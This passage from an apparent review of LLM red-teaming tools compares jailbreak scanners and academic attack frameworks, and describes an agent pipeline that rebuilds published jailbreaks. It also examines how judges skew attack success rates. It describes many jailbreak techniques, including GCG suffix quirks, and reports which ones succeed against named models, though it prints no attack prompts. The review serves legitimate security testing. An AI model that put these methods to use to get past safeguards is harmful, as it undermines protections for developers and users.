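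None of the three tools includes attackers trained by reinforcement learning, such as those of Burzyński and colleagues, in its main list. Training an attacker doesn't fit well in a tool that people expect to install and run within minutes.

FuzzyAI is poorly maintained, but a tester may still want to run it for some techniques that the larger tools lack or feature less prominently. Promptfoo's comparison lists many-shot prompts, genetic search and ArtPrompt, which hides words in pictures made of text characters. Smaller collections also keep appearing. For example, Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* guide describes five published attacks, including Crescendo, GOAT and PAIR, in a toolkit for building AI agents. Academic attack libraries cover more of the research, though many are harder to keep running.

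### What testers still do by hand

Even a well-maintained tool leaves much of the work, including record-keeping, to the tester. In *Jailbreaker* (2026), Gupta, who works at the security company SpecterOps, writes that testers forget which prompt produced a reply, accidentally change the target's settings between runs, or skip the baseline. Testing ten requests with twenty techniques takes 200 runs before any repeats. Gupta says PyRIT's building blocks are flexible but argues that testers shouldn't have to write code to join them for every assessment.

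Testers also have to connect their tools to the client's application. Walton (2026), drawing on experience at the security firm TrustedSec, reports in *LLMHaxor Update* that a year earlier a tester had to write adapters before PyRIT or a similar framework could reach an unfamiliar application. garak and newer tools have made this much simpler, but the tester still has to keep a session open, obtain access tokens and notice when they expire. If a login expires during a test, a script that doesn't check for this could count the error messages as refusals and make the application look safer than it is. Walton also warns that a badly formatted message may test a different layer of the application from the one the tester intended.

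Some clients allow testing only from their own computers, which may have no internet access and may not let the tester install much. Most of the tools need many other pieces of software installed, so Walton wants something that runs from a user's own folder with a small local model.

Both writers are presenting their own tools, Jailbreaker and LLMHaxor, so they have a reason to stress what other tools lack. But their needs conflict. Jailbreaker runs as a web application with its own database, which a locked-down client machine would not allow. This difference makes their shared complaint that the attack itself is often a small part of the job more credible.

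*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a paper from the security company Dreadnode, similarly criticizes garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo for requiring an operator to configure them. It proposes an AI agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, then chooses the attacks, runs them and writes the report. This too is the company's own product. The agent could save a lot of work, but a tester who wants repeatable results would need a record of every choice it made.

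The larger projects are working on these problems. In October 2025, Promptfoo added a way to import connection details from other software, and in January 2026 it improved its support for sessions. PyRIT can operate a web browser, and garak can connect through WebSockets, the streaming connections that many chat applications use. Walton thinks the problems remain but have become less severe.

### Who pays for the upkeep?

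Large technology companies pay for most of the maintenance of these tools, and they have commercial reasons to continue. Microsoft uses PyRIT in the AI Red Teaming Agent that it offers customers of its Foundry platform (Microsoft, 2025). If PyRIT broke, that product could break too, so PyRIT's release process includes tests for partner teams. The people responsible for PyRIT include Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations for Microsoft's AI Red Team, and Roman Lutz, an engineer who builds the team's tools, both interviewed in Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*.

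garak began as a project of the researcher Leon Derczynski and is now NVIDIA's. NVIDIA also distributes it as a ready-to-run package in its own software catalogue. Interest extends beyond the company. In Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, published a beginner's guide to scanning a model on one's own hardware.

Outsiders also do some of the work. By February 2026, PyRIT had 117 contributors, according to Cankurt, and garak had 71, according to AppSec Santa. Volunteers can be an important source of new attacks, and outside contributors added both GCG and TAP to PyRIT. But someone has to review, test and maintain their code, and this less exciting work is more dependable when a company pays people to do it.

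Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI, which announced in March that it would buy the company and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). At the time, Promptfoo was a start-up with 23 staff and money from two venture capital firms. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version, and Webster and D'Angelo added in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would still support a wide range of models and providers. The project was still publishing releases seven months later, so OpenAI has so far kept at least its promise to continue development.

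The purchase raises a conflict of interest, because companies use Promptfoo to test OpenAI's models alongside its competitors'. There is no sign that OpenAI has tilted the results, and doing so openly would be difficult because anyone can read the code. Subtler effects are more plausible, since OpenAI decides which attacks to add first, which models get early support and what the default grader counts as a failure. Even if made honestly, these choices could favour its own products.

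The same concern applies to Microsoft, NVIDIA and Tencent. They all develop language models, so every well-maintained scanner in the table belongs to a company with its own models to promote. But these companies also need good tests for their own products, since a tool that missed serious weaknesses would harm them too. Someone comparing models from different developers could reduce the risk of bias by using two tools with different owners and a judge from a third company.

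The UK AI Security Institute, which backs Inspect, doesn't sell models, so it has less reason to favour one developer. But it depends on public money, and a future government could change its priorities. Petri's move from Anthropic to Meridian Labs probably makes it more independent too, although Meridian, a nonprofit, still needs funding.

All seven tools in the table use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, so if an owner loses interest, anyone can copy the code and continue the project under another name. The new maintainers would not get the company's engineers or hosted services. Promptfoo's free edition is already limited to 10,000 probes a month. If each message to the target counts as a probe, a PAIR-style attack using its full 90 queries per request would reach the limit after 111 requests.

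More tools may soon have new owners. Agent Security Index reports that the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode on 3 November 2026 and that the software company Anaconda announced a deal for Enkrypt AI in August. Dreadnode and Enkrypt AI both sell commercial red-teaming platforms. A team that depends on one tool should keep its requests, prompts and results in a format that another tool can read.

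### Do scanners lag behind harnesses?

The leading scanners are about as actively maintained as Inspect. On 9 November, Inspect's latest release was two days old, AI-Infra-Guard's four, Promptfoo's 15, garak's 24 and PyRIT's 66. Developers had changed the code of all five within the previous four days. The gaps between releases differ partly because some teams publish every small fix and others save up their changes.

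FuzzyAI and DeepTeam do lag, but comparing six scanners with a single successful harness is unfair to the scanners. Harnesses also fall out of use. Apollo Research, for example, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect. A fair test would count how many of all the harnesses and scanners in use in, say, 2024 still work.

Scanners may be more likely to stay maintained when their owners rely on them elsewhere. Microsoft has built a product on PyRIT, NVIDIA includes garak in its catalogue, and OpenAI bought Promptfoo for use in Frontier. Company ownership alone doesn't explain which scanners survive, since FuzzyAI also has a company behind it. With so few tools this is only a guess, but it suggests checking who else depends on a tool before adopting it.

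Scanners also need more maintenance than Inspect. Inspect's developers have to maintain the connections, the logs and the code that runs a test, but can leave the attacks to the user. A scanner's developers must do the same work and also replace prompts that models now refuse, add newly published attacks and adjust the detectors. A scanner can therefore publish releases as often as Inspect while its attacks fall further behind the research.

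## Why does attack code from research papers fall out of use, and can it be kept running?

Researchers usually publish a new jailbreak as a paper with its own code repository, as with PAIR and TAP. They write the code for their own experiments, using the models and software current at the time. Since 2024, several academic groups have collected attacks from many papers into shared frameworks, so that testers don't have to get each repository working separately. The oldest of these frameworks now receive few or no updates.

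### From single repositories to shared frameworks

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released HarmBench in February 2024. According to SourcePulse's *HarmBench* page, the first release covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. HarmBench generates attack prompts, collects the replies and judges them with its own classifiers. Version 1.0 added ready-made attack prompts, so a tester can try a new model without running the attack methods first.

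*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) archives the results of attacks instead of their code. The archive holds the prompts that PAIR, GCG and other attacks produced, along with the models' replies and the judge's verdicts. The benchmark has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same subjects. It includes five defences but leaves out standard versions of the attacks, because adaptive attacks differ from one defence to another.

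EasyJailbreak instead rebuilt the attacks from interchangeable parts. *EasyJailbreak* (2024) reports that 11 attacks tested on ten models had an average success rate of 60%. The repository now lists 12 attacks.

Later frameworks added defences and more models. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 attacks with 16 defences and seven ways of scoring replies. *PandaGuard* (2025) describes a larger experiment, with 19 attacks, 12 defences and 49 models, which used more than 3 billion tokens. TeleAI-Safety followed in December 2025 and OpenRT in January 2026. OpenRT is for multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text.

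| Framework | What it collected | Latest activity on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench (February 2024) | 18 attacks, 33 models | Last commit between about mid-2024 and mid-2025 |
| JailbreakBench (March 2024) | 200 requests, five defences and an archive of jailbreak prompts | Last release June 2024, last code change April 2025 |
| EasyJailbreak (March 2024) | 12 attacks | Last code change March 2025 |
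| AISafetyLab (February 2025) | 13 attacks, 16 defences | Updated August 2025 |
| PandaGuard (May 2025) | 19 attacks, 12 defences, 49 models | Paper, May 2025 |
| TeleAI-Safety (December 2025) | Attacks, defences and evaluation methods | Paper, December 2025 |
| OpenRT (January 2026) | Attacks on multimodal models | Paper, January 2026 |

These dates are less reliable than the ones for the industry scanners because they come from older snapshots. The evidence is best for JailbreakBench. Its last release and code change are dated on the *jailbreakbench* page of Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects. In early 2026, SourcePulse's *jailbreakbench* page showed no commits for nine months and no new bug reports or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. The date on Ecosyste.ms' *EasyJailbreak* page comes from a check in August 2025, so the code may have changed since. The last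 three rows give only the date of a paper, which shows when a project appeared but not whether it has been maintained.

The requests in these benchmarks have stayed usable longer than the software, because a list of requests is a text file and needs no compatibility updates. Dou and Yang used 200 HarmBench requests to test AJAR in 2026, long after work on HarmBench had slowed.

### Why the code stops working

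Attack code falls out of use partly because companies change or withdraw their models. Chao and colleagues complained in 2024 that many published attacks were impossible to reproduce, because researchers had withheld their prompts or code or had relied on company interfaces that change. An attack can also break when a model it uses as a helper, rather than as the target, disappears. The code for the ABJ attack used a helper model from a provider that was no longer available, so the developers of Jailbreak Foundry had to replace it with GPT-4o mini when they rebuilt the attack.

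Attack code also depends on other people's software, which changes. JailbreakBench reaches hosted models through LiteLLM, a library that translates requests into each provider's format. According to Ecosyste.ms' *jailbreakbench* page, it allows only LiteLLM versions that begin with 1.20. This limit protects JailbreakBench from later changes to LiteLLM, but it also excludes any support for new models added since. A tester who needs that support has to lift the limit and fix whatever breaks. SourcePulse notes that some of HarmBench's attacks may also need manual configuration for new models. Zhang and colleagues found that even when authors share their code, setting up the right software and adapting the code to other models can take considerable effort.

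Most of the code in a typical repository may have little to do with the attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* counts 536 lines in the repository for DeepInception, which uses a fictional framing, and only 18 of them contain the attack. For ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and puts it inside another task, it counts 218 out of 2,081. The remaining code does things like load data, call models and save results. This code is the most exposed to changes in other people's software, and every research group writes its own version of it. The proportion varies, and the attack takes up about three-fifths of the code in the repository for QueryAttack, which turns requests into something like database queries.

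Authors also move on to other work. *Expanding HarmBench*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that HarmBench's makers planned no follow-up but were happy for others to extend it. Outsiders sometimes repair the code in a separate copy, but people who download the original may not know the copy exists. Ecosyste.ms' *HarmBench* page lists one such copy, which a group called AlignmentResearch made to get HarmBench's adversarial training method, R2D2, working. JailbreakBench's Python package has one registered maintainer, so its upkeep may depend on one person's free time.

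Academic incentives probably make this worse, though there is little direct evidence. Researchers can publish a new framework as a conference paper, but usually not a year of bug fixes. The overlap between frameworks fits this explanation. AISafetyLab includes 11 of EasyJailbreak's 12 attacks and only two others. Adding those two to EasyJailbreak would presumably have taken less work than starting again, but it would have been harder to publish. But AISafetyLab also includes a range of defences, and Zhang and colleagues believe it was the first such toolkit to do so. They promised to keep maintaining it, and updates continued for at least six months after the paper.

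Even a framework with active developers falls behind, because someone has to add each new attack by hand. *Jailbreak Foundry* puts the usual delay at weeks or months. AISafetyLab's paper came out in February 2025, and the two attacks it added to EasyJailbreak's list were from 2024.

### How Jailbreak Foundry rebuilds attacks

Jailbreak Foundry, which researchers in China and Australia presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses a team of coding agents to turn papers into code. It also includes a shared library and a common evaluation.

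The shared library contains the code that every attack needs, such as model connections, retries, logging and cost tracking. It also sets a standard form for attacks, so an attack written this way needs only its own logic, and the evaluation can run it without further changes.

Three agents write the attacks, each using a model from a different company. The process runs as follows:

1. The planner, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the paper and any code that its authors released. It writes a specification covering the attack's steps, prompts and settings.
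2. The coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes the attack for the shared library and checks that it runs on at least one request.
3. The auditor, GPT-5.1 Codex, compares the code with the specification line by line, without running it. If anything is missing or different, the coder has to fix it and submit it again. No attack went through more than five rounds.
4. The system runs the finished attack under the paper's original conditions, with the same requests, target model and, where feasible, judge.
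5. If the success rate is more than ten percentage points below the published one, another agent, Claude Code, looks for the cause and attempts one repair. The system keeps the repaired version if it scores at least as well.

The researchers used agents to rebuild 30 attacks from papers published between October 2023 and December 2025. Eight had no usable code, so the agents worked from the paper alone. The total includes some close variants, and *Jailbreak Foundry* counts 26 separate implementations. Rebuilding an attack took 28.2 minutes on average, ranging from three to 96, and used about 3.9 million tokens. Of these, 3.2 million came from a cache, which usually makes them much cheaper.

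The planner seems to matter most. When the researchers replaced Gemini with Kimi K2.5, the success rate of GTA, a complex attack, fell from 100% to 46%. Without a planner it was 94%, so a poor plan was worse than none. They tested this on only three attacks, and on the simplest one Kimi did slightly better than Gemini.

For the attacks that had original code, the rebuilt versions cut the total by 58%, from 22,714 lines to 9,549. The *Jailbreak Foundry* package page gives the reduction as 42%, but that is the share of code that remained. The 9,549 lines exclude the shared library, which has another 2,014. Including the library makes the reduction 49%, though its share of the total would shrink as developers added more attacks.

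*Jailbreak Foundry* also reports that 82.5% of the code is reused on average. This figure counts the entire library towards each attack, even when the attack needs only part of it, so the line counts are a better guide to the work saved.

### How close are the copies to the originals?

On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the published ones. This average understates the typical error because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one attack scored 20 points too high and another 20 points too low, their mean deviation would be zero.

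The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, is a better measure. *Jailbreak Foundry* reports it as 5.7 points, but three of the differences it lists don't match the success rates beside them, and correcting these raises the gap to 5.9. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than ten.

Some of this gap is probably chance. Many of the success rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that those tests used 50 requests. With 50 requests and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is nearly 6 points. Rerunning the original code could easily give a result that far from the published figure, so a gap of 5.9 points is a good result.

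The average deviation is close to zero partly because the repair step applies only to attacks that score too low, which pushes the average up. The step ran on six attacks, improved five, and cut the mean shortfall of the six from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the mean deviation across all 30 attacks would still have been small, at about −1.5 points instead of +0.26.

Attacks that scored too high received no such check. The rebuilt SATA-MLM, which hides sensitive words and has the model fill them in, succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with 68% in the original paper. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to better retries and a more consistent choice of which word to hide. The stronger attack might be useful to a red team, but someone trying to reproduce the paper would be testing a different attack from the original.

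To measure how much the original code helps, the researchers also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with its code as well. The mean success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The difference between the two versions was about 5 points for EquaCode, which mainly uses a template, and 48.6 points for GTA, which runs a long conversation based on game theory. A paper may describe an attack like GTA correctly but leave out default settings and prompt details that the attack needs to work well.

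These five attacks probably exaggerate the usual benefit of having the original code, because the researchers chose some of them for having gained the most over the published results. Across the full set of 30, the eight attacks with no usable code finished an average of 4.5 points below their published rates, and the other 22 finished 2.0 points above. These are different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but the usual benefit looks closer to 6 or 7 points than to 20. Old repositories are worth keeping even when nobody can run them, because the agents only read the original code and never ran it.

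A similar success rate doesn't prove that an attack works in the same way, so the researchers compared four of the rebuilt attacks with the original code on eight criteria, such as steps, prompts and stopping rule. All four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16, and the differences were mostly in default settings or in extra code that would not normally run. For most of the other 26, the evidence that they match the originals is a success rate and approval by another model.

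### What thirty attacks found on ten models

The researchers then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using requests from the 2023 dataset AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge. The results are a good reason to keep a collection of attacks up to date.

| Target | Mean success rate | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

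TAP and DeepInception, both from 2023, never succeeded on GPT-5.1, but newer attacks often did. JAIL-CON, an attack from October 2025 that interleaves the harmful request with a second task, succeeded 94% of the time in one version and 90% in another. AIR, a multi-turn attack from 2024 that refers to the harmful request indirectly, succeeded 78% of the time. A tester who had only TAP and DeepInception could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

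GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average attack success rate of the ten models, at 9.1%, and completely resisted half of the attacks. But Mousetrap, which makes the model decode a request through several steps, succeeded on 82% of requests, and a developer who looked only at the average would miss this. The average also depends on which papers are in the collection, so adding ten weak attacks would make every model look safer.

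*Jailbreak Foundry* also compares types of attack, but some of these comparisons rest on very few examples. On GPT-5.1, attacks that try many random variations had an average success rate of 50.9%, while those that revise their prompts using the target's replies averaged 26.8%. The first group has only five attacks, and two of them are versions of JAIL-CON. The other three averaged about 23.5%, so the gap comes from JAIL-CON and is weak evidence that feedback is of little use against GPT-5.1.

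Results also depend heavily on the target model. Attacks that write the request as code, a query or another formal structure averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. These averages cover only three attacks, but the gap is large enough that a tester has reason to be wary of choosing attacks for one model because they worked on another.

PAIR and GTA also used far more tokens per request than ReNeLLM, EquaCode or AIR, so a high success rate may partly reflect greater token use. The researchers kept each paper's own settings, which suits a test of how faithful the copies are but makes the attacks harder to rank.

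Most of the targets were old by the time the researchers presented the work. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and even the newest, GPT-5.1, is older than the models companies now sell. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current products. The uneven pattern may well persist, though, since a developer can train a model against known attacks without protecting it against a new one.

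The collection also has gaps. The researchers included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and left out white-box attacks, such as GCG, and multimodal attacks, which use images or sound. White-box attacks would need an interface for gradients, which the shared library doesn't have. A tester who wants GCG can use PyRIT, or use EasyJailbreak or AISafetyLab and deal with their ageing dependencies.

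### Does cheap regeneration replace maintenance?

If an agent can rebuild an attack in half an hour, a team has less reason to keep old attack code running. It could preserve the paper and the original repository, maintain one shared library, and generate the attack again whenever an interface changes. The *Jailbreak Foundry* package also includes a program that searches for jailbreak papers from the past two weeks, selects practical black-box attacks that use only text, then builds and tests them. Coding agents have improved since the researchers chose theirs, so building attacks should now be faster and more reliable.

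Regenerating attack code probably reduces the total work, but it shifts much of the remaining work to auditing. A broken attack or an expired login can make a target look safer than it is, because the log shows only a low success rate. The version of GTA that agents wrote without the original code succeeded about half as often as the version built with it. A tester who had only the weaker version and no published figure for comparison could have taken its low success rate as evidence that the target was safe.

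The auditing agent doesn't solve this problem. At least four of the six attacks that needed repairs had already passed its line-by-line check. It compared the code with the planner's specification, so it could easily miss a detail that the planner had left out. The auditor still seems worth having, since removing it lowered the success rate of all three attacks the researchers tested without it, by 2 to 16.4 points. But the most useful check was to run the attack and compare the result with the paper's.

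That check requires access to the model the paper originally attacked. The researchers tested almost all of the rebuilt attacks on GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, because the papers used those models. Once OpenAI withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the comparison, and an agent that rebuilds the attack later will have no reliable score to match. Model retirement therefore causes problems for rebuilt code as well as for the original.

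The shared library needs maintenance too. The agents can't change its basic structure, so an attack that doesn't fit still needs an engineer. Its documentation can also fall behind. The *Jailbreak Foundry* package page lists Claude 3 models from 2024 as the supported Anthropic models, although the researchers' experiments used later ones. It is too early to tell whether its developers will maintain it for longer than the makers of HarmBench or EasyJailbreak maintained theirs.

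Automatic building also creates a security risk. The agents read papers and repositories from strangers, and either could contain a prompt injection that changes what the agents write. *Jailbreak Foundry* leaves stronger protection against this to future work. Until then, a company that runs the pipeline on new papers should do so in a sandbox.

Auditing would be easier if researchers published a reference result that others could repeat for years. JailbreakBench already comes close to this by requiring anyone who submits an attack to provide prompts for Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, two old open-weight models that remain available to anyone who has downloaded them. Results on these models reveal little about current ones, but they are a good way to check a rebuilt attack. A tester can run the attack on the same model and compare its prompts and success rate with those in the archive to check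 whether the code still works before trying it on a new model.

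## How far can the success rates these tools report be trusted?

Reproducing a published attack success rate (ASR) shows that old attack code still works, but the published rate may have been wrong. Mistakes or undisclosed choices in the attack code, the model's settings, the number of attempts or the judge can change the ASR substantially. Some make a model look safer than it is and others make it look more dangerous, so a tester can't treat a reported rate as a minimum or a maximum.

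### Faults in the code

Suffix attacks such as GCG are easy to get wrong because they search over tokens, while a real user can only send text. Suppose a tokeniser has tokens for "sun", "flower" and "sunflower", the request ends in "sun", and the search puts the token "flower" straight after it. Many programs check a suffix by turning it into text and back into tokens, and "flower" passes because it comes back unchanged. But when someone sends the whole prompt as text, the tokeniser produces the single token "sunflower". The model then receives different tokens from the ones the program tested, and the attack may fail. The same can happen where the end of the suffix meets the markers that close the user's message.

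*AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that tokenises the whole conversation at once and discards any candidate token sequence that no text could produce. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this check discarded 56.4% of the candidates, compared with 54.7% for the check in nanoGCG, a widely used version of the attack. The difference is small but affected 94% of the runs.

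Fixing this and other token faults raised GCG's measured success by up to 28% on some models. The stricter check probably contributed little, since it only removes candidates. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on the separate faults, though it isn't independent of *AdversariaLLM*, because Tim Beyer is the contact author of that paper too. Llama 2 7B starts every reply with a whitespace token, which is invisible in the finished text. Allowing for this token in the attack code raised GCG's success rate from 63% to 91% of requests.

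Beyer and colleagues also ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B and changed one setting at a time.

| Version of the test | GCG's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's recommended prompt format, strict token check | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default prompt format | 85% |
| nanoGCG's token check | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the suffix | 73% |
| Model weights stored in 8 bits | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

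A careful researcher could have chosen any of these. Each rate comes from 100 requests, so some of the smaller differences could be chance, but the 30-point drop without a system prompt is too large to be chance. Someone who left out the system prompt to keep the test simple would have concluded that the model was much harder to break.

The opening that GCG is set to produce can also favour some models over others. Most datasets supply nearly the same agreeable opening for every request. Beyer and colleagues measured how natural this kind of opening was for several models in reply to a harmless request for a blog post, and found large differences. A model that usually words its agreement differently is harder to steer with GCG, so it looks more robust than it is. The same effect can make defences look stronger than they are. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, is fairly resistant to other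 attacks that target the same openings, but it is still vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less.

Testers usually run prompts through a local model in batches to save time. When the prompts in a batch differ in length, standard software may give different answers from those it gives one prompt at a time, even with randomness switched off. On Llama 3.1 8B, *AdversariaLLM* reports that the standard code matched the one-at-a-time answer in only 19% of cases. Its own replacement code matched in 71%, but did slightly worse than the standard code on Phi-3 mini. These mismatches seem more likely to add noise than to favour attacks or defences, but they mean that two runs can differ because someone changed the batch size.

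A badly built defence can achieve a low attack success rate (ASR) by blocking harmless answers as well as harmful ones. PromptSecurity, the test platform from Hong and colleagues, includes an output filter that cut the average ASR on six hosted models from 26.5% to 2.7%, the lowest of the five defences tried on those models. According to an appendix, the filter blocks any reply in which it finds no refusal phrase. By default it can therefore block ordinary answers that contain none of its forbidden words. With the filter on, accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions fell by 60.6 percentage points.

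### Should a useless answer count?

Most automated judges are trained classifiers, general language models prompted with marking instructions, or keyword rules that look for refusal phrases. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) make the main objection to keyword rules, and to some of the other judges, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They argue that an attacker wants useful information, but many judges count answers that contain none as successes. They tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for translating requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 did reply, but its full replies were mostly vague or incoherent.

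"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" reports two tests of the hypothesis that jailbreaks make models less capable. The first used Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin answers without a jailbreak, any jailbreak that lowers its score must have made its answers worse. The jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to answer tended to lower Dolphin's scores most. The second test applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o and found a similar pattern. This makes sense for encoded prompts, because the model has to spend effort decoding them. PAIR and a persuasion attack were exceptions to the pattern, and both got useful answers.

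To check the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies. They then compared the median ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the scores from nine automated judges, six of which are in the table.

| Judge | Kind | Average overestimate | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String matching | Keyword rule | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
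| PAIR's judge | Prompted model | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Content filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench | Trained classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, with instructions | Prompted model | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, trained | Trained classifier | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

In the last column, 1 means that the judge ranked the jailbreaks in the same order as people did, and −1 means the reverse order. The keyword rule was worse than useless for ranking, since it tended to put the less harmful jailbreaks first. (The ranking column covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

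These results slightly overstate how accurate the good judges are. The paper's figures imply that people rated about three-quarters of the replies as completely harmless, and those are easy to grade. On the rest, the average error of StrongREJECT's prompted version was 0.20, compared with 0.08 across all replies. It is good at spotting empty answers but less accurate at grading partly useful ones.

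These results are now outdated for the models, but they are still relevant to scanners. A scanner's detector is a kind of judge, and one that only checks for missing refusal phrases is likely to make the same errors as the keyword rule. Testers should check which detector a probe uses before interpreting its failure rate. If the detector matches strings, a high rate may not mean much by itself, and testers should read the replies.

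A newer comparison, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), found even larger gaps between judges. It tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests for each model, and scored the replies with a keyword rule, a trained classifier and Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions.

| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Prompted judge |
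| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, but last under the prompted judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies selected for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts these replies as successes because they contain no refusal. The prompted judge is clearly more accurate here.

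The prompted judge isn't always the strictest of the three, however. It accepted more than a third of the DeepInception replies, while the trained classifier rejected them all. DeepInception asks for layered science fiction, so the classifier may have failed to recognise harmful material inside a story, or the prompted judge may have been too lenient. Without human labels for these replies, it is unclear which explanation is right.

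Even a good judge can produce a misleading success rate if the tester copies a threshold without checking the scale. Nguyen and Beyer both use a StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1 and count scores above 0.5 as successes. The version in Inspect averages raw marks from 1 to 5, so the least useful answer that isn't a refusal gets 1. A tester who applied the 0.5 threshold there would count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, however useless it was.

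### Judging the same answers twice

HarmBench's classifier did well in the 2024 comparison, but its verdict also depends on the description of the prohibited behaviour that the tester supplies with the reply. When an attack has disguised the request, the tester could use either the original request or the disguised prompt as that description.

Hong and colleagues tried both. Their main experiment covers 11 models, 20 attacks, nine defences and three judges, but this test used saved replies from one attack, ABJ, on one target, Qwen3-8B. ABJ uses a helper model to turn the request into a description of a character, which the target has to analyse. The researchers collected replies with four different helpers and judged each set again without querying the target.

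| Helper model | HarmBench with the disguised prompt | HarmBench with the original request | GPT-4.1 mini with the reply only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |

The two HarmBench columns differ by 71 to 87 percentage points, although they score the same replies with the same classifier. The classifier may be reacting to harmful material in the disguised prompt when it is given that prompt. If it is given the original request instead, it may miss a harmful reply because the reply answers the disguised version and doesn't match the request.

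Hong and colleagues use the last column for their main results. GPT-4.1 mini is given only the reply, which removes the mismatch but leaves it unable to check whether the reply answers the request. Its instructions also tell it to look for "potentially harmful" content, which is a low standard. Hong and colleagues did not compare any of the three judges with human labels, so the true success rate in the first row could be almost anywhere between the HarmBench figures.

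The choice of judge can change whether a defence appears to work. RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, raised the average attack success rate by 3.2 points with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. It lowered the rate by 2.0 points with a refusal-phrase rule as the judge, and by 0.8 points with HarmBench, though the 0.8-point drop could be chance.

Switching judges can change how attacks and models rank, because the gap between two judges' success rates isn't constant. Beyer and colleagues compared two judges on 5.3 million replies from 10 attacks and 25 models. HarmBench's classifier gave higher success rates than StrongREJECT's, but the gap varied widely, reaching 25 points for one attack and 24 for one model. Using a single judge throughout, as *Jailbreak Foundry* does, makes results consistent, but that judge can still score some attacks too high or too low relative to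 others.

Errors of this kind can decide a comparison between companies. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a 2024 OpenAI paper that compared its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. Reading the numbers off a chart, they estimated that the automated judge had o1 withstanding 274 of the attacks and Claude 247. A gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. But the paper's appendix also had results that people had checked, and there the models scored 92% and 90%, a gap that chance would produce about 38% of the time. The automated judge had underestimated both models, and Claude by more. (Beyer and colleagues still accept the paper's broader conclusions, because larger internal tests supported them.)

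### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If testers know how often a judge is wrong, they can estimate the true success rate. They need the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its specificity, the share of real failures that it marks as failures. The observed rate combines correctly marked successes with failures that the judge marked as successes:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

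Solving for the true rate gives the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports a success rate of 10%. The true rate is then

(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 5.9%

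In a test with 1,000 replies, about 59 would be real successes. The judge would catch 53 of them and also mark 47 of the 941 failures as successes, so 47 of the 100 reported jailbreaks would be false, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time. This happens because real successes are rare, as they usually are with a well-defended model.

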